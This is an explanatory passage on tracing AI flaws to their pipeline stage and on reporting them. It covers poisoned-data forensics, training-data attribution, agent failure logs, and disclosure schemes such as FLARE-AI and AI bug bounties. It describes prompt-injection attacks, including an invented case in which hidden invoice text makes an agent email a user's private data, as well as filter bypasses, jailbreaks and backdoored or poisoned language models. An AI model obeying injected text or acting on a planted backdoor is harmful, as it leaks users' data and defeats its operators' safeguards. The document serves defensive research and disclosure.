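Replacing model A with model B cuts the success rate from 60% to 25%, a much larger drop than chance would normally produce in 100 attempts. The models therefore differ in how easily they follow the attacker. The gap between 60 and 57 could easily be chance, so there is no sign that fine-tuning introduced the weakness. The filter looks almost perfect until the attacker rewords the request. Isolation protects the server with either model, even though both write malicious code as often as before. (Zero successes in 100 attempts does not prove that the attack is impossible.)

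Model B might also score lower because it is worse at writing code of any kind. The investigator should therefore give every configuration some ordinary questions as well. If B fails many of them, its lower attack rate is weak evidence that it is safer.

### Why the repair belongs to the application

In this example the susceptibility comes from the model, since it turns the attacker's text into malicious code. Further training could make that less frequent, but an attacker can keep trying. If training reduced model A's rate to 8% per attempt, and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 30 attempts would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The library's maintainers also do not control which model each customer connects, but isolation works with every model.

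The amount of harm also depends on the application. Wang and colleagues sort their 24 cases of software trusting a model's output by result: 11 led to unwanted code or commands, 5 to database queries, 4 to file manipulation, 3 to malicious scripts in web pages and 1 to unwanted requests from the server. They class all 24 as failures to validate output, which places the mistake in the software that received the text.

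LlamaIndex's maintainers first tried a filter. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-3098* (April 2024) describes a way around it. The database's *CVE-2024-3271* describes another, which defeated a check for underscores in the generated code. HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) then showed that the libraries the filter permitted included functions an attacker could misuse.

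NVIDIA discusses a similar case, in which a library's maintainers responded to a disclosure by having a language model check the generated code. NVIDIA thinks attackers could bypass that check too, and recommends treating all AI-generated code as untrusted and isolating it where necessary.

The maintainers replied to HiddenLayer on the day of its report, 6 June 2024. They said code in their experimental package was exempt from CVE identifiers because the risk was already known and the documentation warned about it. LlamaIndex's current documentation, *Pandas Query Engine*, warns that the feature can run arbitrary code and advises against using it in production without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines. In practice, this leaves much of the repair to whoever builds or deploys a product with the library.

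Even isolated code needs the table it is supposed to analyse, so an attacker might make it return a false answer or, if the container has internet access, send the data elsewhere. A less susceptible model would help with both problems.

### Tracing poisoned training data

Substitution is harder when the suspect component is the training data. An investigator could remove one example, retrain the model and repeat the attack, but doing this for each of several million examples would take too much computation, so researchers have developed approximations.

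*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system for image and malware classifiers. The system starts with one input that the model misclassified, and needs the model and all of its training data.

1. Estimate how each training example affected the model's parameters, using a gradient (the direction and size of the change that an example would cause in training).
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
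3. Adjust the model so that it approximately "unlearns" one cluster, and repeat the attack.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, treat that cluster as innocent and discard it. Divide what remains and continue until no more examples can be ruled out.

The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in a given label. Let F be the original model, F⁻ the model after unlearning the cluster, x the attack input and y the wrong label. The cluster counts as innocent if ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y). In one standard image test, the original loss was 0.09. It averaged 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster and 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one.

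Shan and colleagues worked with groups of examples because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. When they scored examples individually with influence functions, an older technique, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69% on the same image test. Their clustering method reached at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall across all the main attacks.

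Those tests were favourable to the tool in some respects. The image backdoor attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. The main tests also used only errors caused by poisoning, although an inaccurate model or a specially altered input can produce the same symptom. Shan and colleagues discuss using their tool to tell whether poisoning was the cause, but did not study this comprehensively. The tool only identifies examples, so the developer still needs records of where the data came from to find a dishonest supplier or a breached server.

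In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) later adapted the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. They traced attacks to the participants responsible. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models that complete code. They typically hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, far less than 10%. Under these conditions, Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack.

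Gao and colleagues' own system, CodeTracer, does not use gradients, which they say service providers do not usually keep. A language model writes a description of the malicious completion, a search finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing. In the main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned examples and cost about $0.33 per malicious completion. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time.

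CodeTracer's reported false positive rate rounds to zero, but this is misleading when so few files are poisoned. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. Only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. A developer who wants to clean a dataset can easily do without 40 files, but a false flag would matter a great deal to a contributor whom the developer accused of sabotage because of it.

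CodeTracer also relies on the poisoned examples resembling the malicious output, which they don't always do. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to teach language models secret responses that never appeared in the training data. A search for similar content could miss such an attack.

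Larger datasets make poisoned samples harder to find but do not necessarily protect the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that an attacker does not need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. It also notes that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

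Poison tracing is part of a wider field, training-data attribution, which also deals with flaws that no attacker planted. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the task as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. A common score has the form gᵀH⁻¹h, where h is the gradient for the training example, g is the gradient for the output under investigation, and H describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters. A high score means training on the example pushed the model towards that output.

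Only retraining gives the exact answer, and even that is noisy, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that an attribution method can therefore match the results of retraining quite well without being better at finding the responsible examples.

Reddy and colleagues left out the curvature term H and computed gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They tested the method on the models that had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code, measuring how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one. It did so 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%, so the Qwen model's scores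 are of very little use for judging any individual example.

The method was more useful as a filter. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe responses, nearly 190,000 in all, and trained several models on the rest. The success rate of one automated jailbreak method fell by up to 22%. With so many examples removed, some may well have been harmless. The result shows that the data contributed to the weakness and that filtering can partly repair it, but it does not establish which examples were responsible.

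Attribution methods can also disagree. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test with 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned, in which gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. A method based on the model's internal representations achieved nearly 100% precision. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer blaming a data supplier, for instance, would have a reason to do so.

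### Finding the step at which a group of agents failed

Attribution can also begin with a log of what an AI system did. In a multi-agent system, several agents take turns working on a task, and an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's mistake in a failed run a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later actions adjust, would make the task succeed. When there are several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

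The Who&When benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for the failure in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these by discussion, so some of the benchmark's "correct" answers are negotiated judgements.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy on average. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but averaged only 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero. The models did better at finding patterns across many failures. With all three methods tested, the models and the experts identified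 the same agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors in one well-developed system.

These tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and current models may do considerably better. Researchers have also proposed newer methods, including RAFFLES (2025), which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites.

Even a perfect score on Who&When would leave a security team with more work to do. Its tasks are ordinary ones that went wrong without an attacker, and identifying the agent at fault doesn't establish which pipeline stage the flaw came from. If a browsing agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, the team may be able to see from the log exactly when this happened, but they still have to find out whether a different model, a narrower permission or a change to the agent's instructions would have prevented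 it. Choosing the earliest error is also a convention, and the easiest repair may come later in the run.

### What an outsider can establish

Many finders can only send inputs to a model and receive its outputs through a programming interface (API). They can still measure how often an attack works, compare the available models and versions, and connect a model to their own test application. In the LlamaIndex example, the library was open source, so an outsider could have filled in every row of the table except the one for model A before fine-tuning, which would have required the developer to make that version available.

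Outsiders can test much less in a closed product. Adversa could observe how xAI's agent behaved but could not replace the agent software while keeping the same model. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The reason for a drop in an attack's success rate, such as the one Adversa saw with Gemini, can also be unclear.

Most of the forensic methods also require more than API access. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, and poison tracing requires the training data. *DataDignity* (2026) tested whether researchers could match a model's answers to their source documents, and it gave the attribution methods the full collection of candidate documents. Outsiders rarely have anything comparable for a commercial model.

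Public weights help because anyone can compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions or examine the weights directly, but the training data may still be missing. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers auditors in this position, including cases where the attacker has deleted the poisoned data, and tests ways to draw out a hidden backdoor. Some of its deliberately poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak in general. A finder might therefore report what looks like an ordinary jailbreak without realising that somebody had tampered with the training data.

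Usually only the vendor has the training data, earlier versions of the model, the filter settings, the hidden instructions and the logs of past requests. Google advises developers to record each model's lineage, meaning its datasets, the changes made to them and the resulting models. A developer who later learns that an attacker had access to a training environment can use these records to identify the models that may have been affected, but the records do not prove that the attacker caused any particular flaw.

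Sometimes nobody has all the evidence. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has its own fine-tuning data but may have none of the data used to train the original model. CodeTracer's threat model assumes that the original model was clean, so a provider using CodeTracer would search the fine-tuning data even if the backdoor was already in the original model.

### Flaws with more than one origin

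One objection to all these methods is that some flaws have no single stage of origin. The LlamaIndex attack needed both a model that would write malicious code and an application that would run it. Gao and colleagues tested backdoors made of several pieces of code that were harmless separately but unsafe together. In such cases, there are several correct answers to which stage introduced the flaw. There can still be a definite answer to how to repair it, because an investigator can test whether a given change stops the attack.

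Testing one change at a time can miss the cause of a flaw when components are redundant. Suppose an agent can leak data either by email or through a web request. Blocking only one route does not stop the attack, so someone who tested each block separately would wrongly clear both. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten components that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and 59 attempts at each would require more than 60,000 runs. It is usually quicker to start with everything blocked and restore one component at a time, which would expose both routes in this example.

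Substitution can also mislead when all the available replacements have the same weakness. If five models are about equally susceptible to an attack, swapping one for another will make little difference, and the investigator may wrongly blame the application alone. Recording what each model wrote, as well as whether the server was harmed, helps to show whether the models contributed. A missing login check would let the attacker in whatever the model wrote, whereas a prompt injection succeeds only when the model produces something the attacker can use.

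## What should a report contain, and who should receive it?

Someone who finds a flaw can rarely prove which stage of the pipeline it came from, but they can record facts that would help others work it out. Since 2024, researchers have published several overlapping proposals for what to record and who should receive it. The most developed is FLARE-AI, a reporting form that went online as a demonstration in July 2026.

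### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Vendors and users expect machine-learning models to make mistakes, so a report of one mistake may be worth very little. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. Reporting one missed email gives the vendor at most another training example, whereas reporting an easy way to get any email past the filter reveals a flaw the vendor needs to fix.

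To tell these cases apart, a vendor needs a standard to judge reports against. Cattell and colleagues proposed using the vendor's own documentation, and defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Vendors would extend their model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model, to cover both:

- Intent is what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for every customer with more than 100 devices.
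- Scope mainly lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within the next year.

The card would describe the whole system as well as the model. A language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output, while the system's card states that a separate filter blocks it. If hate speech then reaches a user, the system has a reportable flaw even though the model behaved as documented.

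A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs, say whether the error is a one-off or systematic, and identify the part of the card it contradicts. The vendor would check that the samples support the claim and that the claim is within scope. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder, and this would help when the vendor argues that the samples are unrepresentative. Accepted samples would become automatic tests for later versions, since a flaw can return after a fix.

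This scheme's weakness is that vendors choose what to promise. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral's model card for a base model meant for other companies to build on was too sparse for the process to work. As a partial remedy, they suggest bringing a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the vendor never planned for it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

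### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event as a test of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The organisers had deliberately written a model card that OLMo could not live up to. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties.

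McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the finder had shown a single example of a known type of failure instead of a systematic flaw. They then began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of systematic failure. At the end of the first day, they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer found the changing rules frustrating, but he later demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all. He could discuss his reports with the judges in person, an advantage that is hard to reproduce with a web form.

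Another participant noticed that the card implied OLMo could give legal advice, and showed that its advice was sometimes wrong or invented. The judges changed the card to rule out legal advice, which warned users but did not improve OLMo's answers. When flaws are judged against a model's documentation, a vendor can resolve a reported flaw by narrowing the documented uses instead of fixing the model.

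The trial also showed that it can be hard to tell which component is at fault. Most reports concerned WildGuard, a separate model that screens OLMo's input and output for harmful content. While handling these reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard's connection to OLMo was more permissive than they had expected. Instead of returning a fixed refusal when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way to see it. A report that named only OLMo or WildGuard would have omitted part of the cause, which was how the organisers had connected them.

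The trial is weak evidence about independent panels because people responsible for OLMo's safety programme judged the reports. Volunteers helped participants argue their case.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

In 2025, 34 authors, including security researchers, lawyers and AI developers' staff, proposed a wider system, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Finders would use a standard report that identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and includes tags to help recipients set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also include how often the unwanted output appears.

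Each developer would run a disclosure programme with a published policy and a way for finders to report a flaw anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes it. Longpre and Appel note that many companies offer only an email address, which does not allow anonymous, ongoing contact. They also want programmes to accept safety flaws as well as security flaws, and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action.

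Finally, a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to those affected by the flaw. Recipients could include data providers, system developers, model hubs and hosting services, app developers, distribution platforms and government agencies. These recipients correspond closely to the stages of the pipeline, so the center would have to attribute the flaw at least roughly to a stage before sending the report. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

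One way to simplify distribution is to let recipients choose which reports they get. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, and government agencies to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Subscriptions would help when companies don't publicly disclose that their products use a model, because they could sign up even if the centre had never heard of them. But a finder who does not know which model a product uses cannot tag the report with that model.

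### What existing forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI. Four belong to AI developers, with two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google. The others belong to coordinators, flaw databases, incident databases, a bug bounty platform and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose framework is not yet a public form. The table shows six of the 12, with FLARE-AI for comparison. A range means that some fields depend on earlier answers. The last column shows how many of about 30 kinds of information each form covers. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

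| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (security flaws) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields in a form is a poor guide to how much information it collects. OpenAI's form covers 11 kinds of information with seven fields, while Anthropic's covers 10 with up to 20 fields.

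Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine provide a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A finder who wants to warn every developer therefore has to fill in a separate form for each. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

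The forms also leave out details that recipients want. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that, to prioritise a flaw, they need to know whether it is already public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question. Most forms have a field for the model's name but leave its version and the means of access to a free-text box, if they collect them at all.

On its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CERT/CC asks for the product, the version tested ("unknown" is accepted), and the access or other conditions the attack needs. These questions suit software that people install, but someone using a hosted chatbot may not be able to see a version number. Cattell and colleagues also point out that a finder may be unable to reproduce a problem after the vendor changes the model.

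### How FLARE-AI works

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers, 14 academics, four people from coordination bodies and three from bug bounty platforms. Finders generally wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail. To accommodate both, FLARE-AI shows everyone a few questions and adds the rest only when they are relevant.

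It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form rejects the report and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. None of the three questions covers where in the pipeline the flaw lies.

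The six required fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the categories of impact, and the time. However, an appendix to the paper gives the number as six to eight and says contact details are optional. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, session identifiers that help a developer find the conversation in its logs, supporting files, and whether the flaw is already public.

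FLARE-AI saves the answers as JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so other programs can interpret it. A recipient's software can then identify the affected model or convert the report to the layout that CERT/CC or AVID uses.

FLARE-AI also uses the labels to suggest recipients. It lists the developer of any model named in the report and chooses a coordinator based on the type of flaw. The kind of impact indicates whether the developer's security, privacy, safeguards or user support team should handle the report. The finder decides who receives the report, and can instead download it and send it personally. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. It is also designed to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only public information.

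A structured report can still be vague about the system. The paper's example about extracting part of a model's weights names the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)". Those are three ways of reaching the model, but the attack needs the API. A person can find this in the steps to reproduce the flaw, but software that reads only the system field would miss it.

### Evidence since the release

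FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues say that it could then deliver reports to only a few organisations, and that they were still working to connect it to others.

One of FLARE-AI's connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review each report from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. A report sent this way could reach companies the finder had not considered, but CERT/CC does not take every case. In *Report a Vulnerability*, CERT/CC asks finders to try the vendor first and says it prioritizes flaws that affect several vendors, safety, critical infrastructure or national security.

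Sending a report to VINCE may also not be enough for someone who wants the US government to act. According to a notice on CERT/CC's form, CISA would require anyone reporting to it after 17 November 2026 to use a separate platform, VINCE-NT.

Neither the paper nor the release announcement gives the number of reports filed through FLARE-AI or the number of flaws companies have fixed as a result. Their evidence comes from the design stage, when security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had previously found. The designers then clarified confusing terms and added "unknown" options. This is reasonable evidence that the form became easier to complete, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

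### A sample report

The flaw and names in this example are invented. Ledgerhand is a bookkeeping assistant that reads invoices and can send email. It uses Corvid 3, a language model from another company. A finder discovers that text hidden in an invoice can make Ledgerhand email a list of the user's unpaid accounts to a stranger.

The fields combine those in FLARE-AI with details that developers said they need. The row of comparison tests is an addition.

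| Field | Entry | What it indicates about the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far? | No, tested on the finder's own account | Nothing |
| Possible misuse? | Yes | Nothing; it makes this a vulnerability report |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No | Nothing |
| Reporter | Pseudonym and email address | Nothing, but recipients can request more tests |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:10–17:45 UTC | Which model version and settings were in use |
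| Model | Corvid 3, according to Ledgerhand's help page | A possible source of the weakness |
| Version | Unknown | Corvid's developer must work it out from the time |
| Access channel | Ledgerhand's website | Ledgerhand's instructions, filters and tools were active |
| Surrounding product | Ledgerhand 5.2, default settings, email tool on | The attack worked without any mistake by the user |
| Class of flaw | Prompt injection | The technique, but not the stage |
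| Description | Text hidden in an invoice causes Ledgerhand to email private data | The attack needs access to both documents and email |
| Impact | Loss of confidentiality | Nothing |
| Reproduction rate | 14 of 100 attempts | A baseline for testing changes |
| Comparison tests | Corvid's API with a dummy email tool: 17 of 100. Ledgerhand with email approval on: no emails sent without approval in 100 attempts | The model is susceptible outside Ledgerhand, and a product setting blocks the attack |
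| Prior disclosure | Told Ledgerhand's maker on 4 November; not public | Who may already have changed something |
| Suspected cause | The model obeys text in documents, and the product sends email without asking | The finder's interpretation |

If the finder had written only "Corvid 3", the model's developer might have tried the invoice in its own chatbot. That chatbot had no email tool, so it could not have sent anything, and the developer might have closed the report. When a report names the access channel and the surrounding product, the developer knows what to rebuild before testing.

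Recipients can use the reproduction rate to decide how many times to try the attack. At a rate of 14%, 20 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. But the finder's results are compatible with a true rate as low as about 8.5%, so a cautious recipient would make 34 attempts.

Prior disclosure matters because both companies may make changes at the same time, and each may credit its own change when the attack stops working. With a record of who knew about the flaw, and when, they would at least know whom to ask.

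Both companies should receive this report. Corvid's developer can make the model less likely to obey hidden text, which would also help other products. Ledgerhand's maker can require approval for every email, and can probably do so much sooner. Naming Corvid 3 should lead FLARE-AI to suggest its developer, but the maker of a small bookkeeping product may well not be among the dozens of AI developers it offers as recipients. The finder would then have to send the downloaded report directly to Ledgerhand's maker. *Policy Pulse* argues that flaws in agent frameworks and in the software that lets models use tools need their own reporting path, though someone would still have to know who maintains the software.

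### How much to ask of the finder

Each additional question takes a little of the finder's time and may discourage some people from reporting. But an incomplete report can take the recipient hours to reproduce. Recipients are also getting busier. The software company Directus reports in *AI is straining vulnerability disclosure for maintainers* that it received 39 security reports in 2025 and 230 in the first half of 2026. From 2023 to 2025, it published advisories for 44 of 107 reports, or about 41%. The rest were mostly false positives or problems with configuration or hosting.

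FLARE-AI could add to this workload because it makes sending a report to 12 companies almost as easy as sending it to one. If the report is wrong, 12 teams may each waste time finding that out. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues about floods of reports that differ only slightly in their prompts. They suggested grouping reports by meaning, since a search for identical text would miss these near-duplicates. A coordinator could check a report once before distributing it, though each company would still need to test its own system.

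Government agencies recommend a compromise for software in general. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises vendors to state both the minimum a report must contain and what an ideal one would include. The minimum might be a summary or a demonstration. An ideal report might include a short write-up, an assessment of the impact and a demonstration reduced to its essentials.

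FLARE-AI follows much the same approach, and six required fields seems about right. But apart from the system's name and the time, those fields include little that would help attribute a flaw to a stage. A better rule might be to require what finders have already observed and make anything they must infer optional. The access channel, the product and the number of attempts take seconds to enter. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer, and so should "one success in one attempt", since someone who finds a flaw by accident may not want to repeat it 100 times. A company can still require stronger evidence before paying a bounty.

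The cause of a flaw is harder to report. FLARE-AI has a section for "responsible factors", but academics told Longpre and colleagues that a finder may be unable to tell whether training data, feedback or hidden instructions caused the flaw, especially in a closed system. Requiring an answer would lead finders to guess, and a recipient could mistake a guess for a finding and send the report to the wrong team. It is safer to keep this section optional and label the answer as the finder's best assessment.

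Anonymity protects finders who fear retaliation, but recipients cannot ask an unreachable person for another test. They also cannot give the kind of repeated feedback that helped participants at DEF CON turn weak reports into useful ones. CERT/CC lets finders use a pseudonym on its form and suggests that they create a separate email account, so they stay reachable without revealing their names.

### Flaws passed down the supply chain

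FLARE-AI does not yet handle flaws that spread from one AI system to another through fine-tuning, reliance on an API or shared training data. Longpre and colleagues leave these to future work. This gap matters because thousands of code repositories refer to vulnerable models, and many models are modified copies of others.

Suppose Corvid 3 turns out to be a fine-tuned version of a public model called Rook, and that Rook has the same weakness. A report that names only Corvid 3 will not reach Rook's developer or the other companies that have built on Rook. A supply-chain field would need to record at least the following:

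- The exact component. A name is not enough, because anyone can upload a changed copy under the same name. For public weights, the report could include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does.
- How the components are related. Corvid 3 might be a fine-tuned or compressed copy of Rook, might use it through an API, or might only share some of its training data.
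- Which components someone has tested, and with what result. If nobody has tested Rook, the report should say so.
- Where somebody introduced the flaw, where attackers can exploit it and where somebody can repair it, as three separate entries. Each entry should state whether it is confirmed, suspected or unknown.
- Who maintains each component, whether they know about the flaw, and what they have changed. A corrected version of Rook would not repair copies that other companies have already fine-tuned.

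Most finders could fill in very little of this. Ledgerhand's users may not know that it runs on Corvid, and Corvid's developer may not have said publicly that Corvid comes from Rook. The recipients would have to add what they know, but the system does not store reports. Someone else, most likely a coordinator, would need to keep a shared copy and decide who could see each entry, since a company might consider the origin of its model a trade secret.

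Ordinary software has a partial solution in the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. When a component proves vulnerable, a company can search its lists to find the products that contain it. Cattell and colleagues note that no established tools of this kind exist for training datasets, which may keep changing. They cite the withdrawal of LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions, as evidence that such tracking is necessary. A developer that kept no record of its training data might not know whether a flaw in LAION-5B affected its models.

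## Which flaws do AI companies accept from outside researchers?

Large AI developers generally accept reports of flaws that let an attacker reach someone else's data or account. They mostly exclude jailbreaks and false answers from their public bounties, or ask finders to report them elsewhere. A company may turn down a careful and accurate report because the flaw falls outside its rules.

Piao and colleagues counted how many AI vendors' policies accept reports of particular kinds of flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it, and 10 of 14 accepted prompt injection. Only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and 1 of 7 accepted hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The numbers are small because most of the 264 vendors do not mention AI flaws. Vendors that do not mention these flaws may still fix them. For example, the code editor Cursor's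 policy never mentions AI, but the company fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent.

### Seven programmes compared

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It had paid for some AI flaws since 2023, but two of its engineering managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Under the new program, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Gemini and up to $15,000 in a standard product such as AI Studio, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The reward for the same model weakness can therefore depend on the product in which the finder demonstrates it. Multipliers can raise the top award to $30,000, as *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters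 up to $30K* reports.

OpenAI runs two public programmes, a security bounty and a safety bounty. The security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Pogorelec (2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI (2026) added the safety bounty in March for flaws that could cause real harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

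Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme on 7 May 2026 and moved security reports to a public bounty. Researchers have to apply to join its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Microsoft publishes a severity classification for flaws in all its AI systems and uses it to decide what to pay for under its *Copilot Bounty Program*. Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme takes reports about any company's generative AI systems.

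| Programme | Accepts | Excludes or sends elsewhere | Highest reward | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI rewards | Attacks that alter a victim's account, leak private data or steal model parameters | Jailbreaks and other content problems go to a feedback tool inside each product | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Yes, after reasonable notice |
| OpenAI security | Access to data or features beyond a user's permissions | Abuse and safety flaws go to the safety bounty | $172,000 | Yes, there is a route to publication |
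| OpenAI safety | Prompt injection against agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns | $7,500 | The announcement sets no terms |
| Anthropic security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations; safety concerns go to an email address | The policy gives no maximum | Yes, after written confirmation |
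| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks; software flaws go to the security team | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Microsoft Copilot | Flaws rated Moderate or above | Content problems go to a separate category; flaws in OpenAI's models go to OpenAI | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Under Microsoft's coordinated disclosure rules |
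| Mozilla 0DIN | Six classes of flaw, including prompt injection, data poisoning and theft of weights | The list of classes names no exclusions | The list gives severities, not prices | Yes, there is a route to publication |

OpenAI's maximum bounty for a security flaw is about 23 times its maximum for a safety flaw, but such gaps are not typical. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, of which 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws and four paid less.

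### How the scopes attribute a flaw

AI companies' rules for accepting reports mostly sort flaws by what an attacker gains and who is harmed, and seldom mention pipeline stages. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click on something. It rates copying a model through its ordinary interface as Critical if the weights are confidential and Low if they are public. None of these ratings depends on whether the weakness came from training or from the application.

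Microsoft decides only whether a content problem, such as a forbidden answer, is in scope for investigation, and does not assign it a severity rating. The Copilot bounty requires a severity of at least Moderate, so content problems cannot earn an award. Researchers can still report them through the same website by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact.

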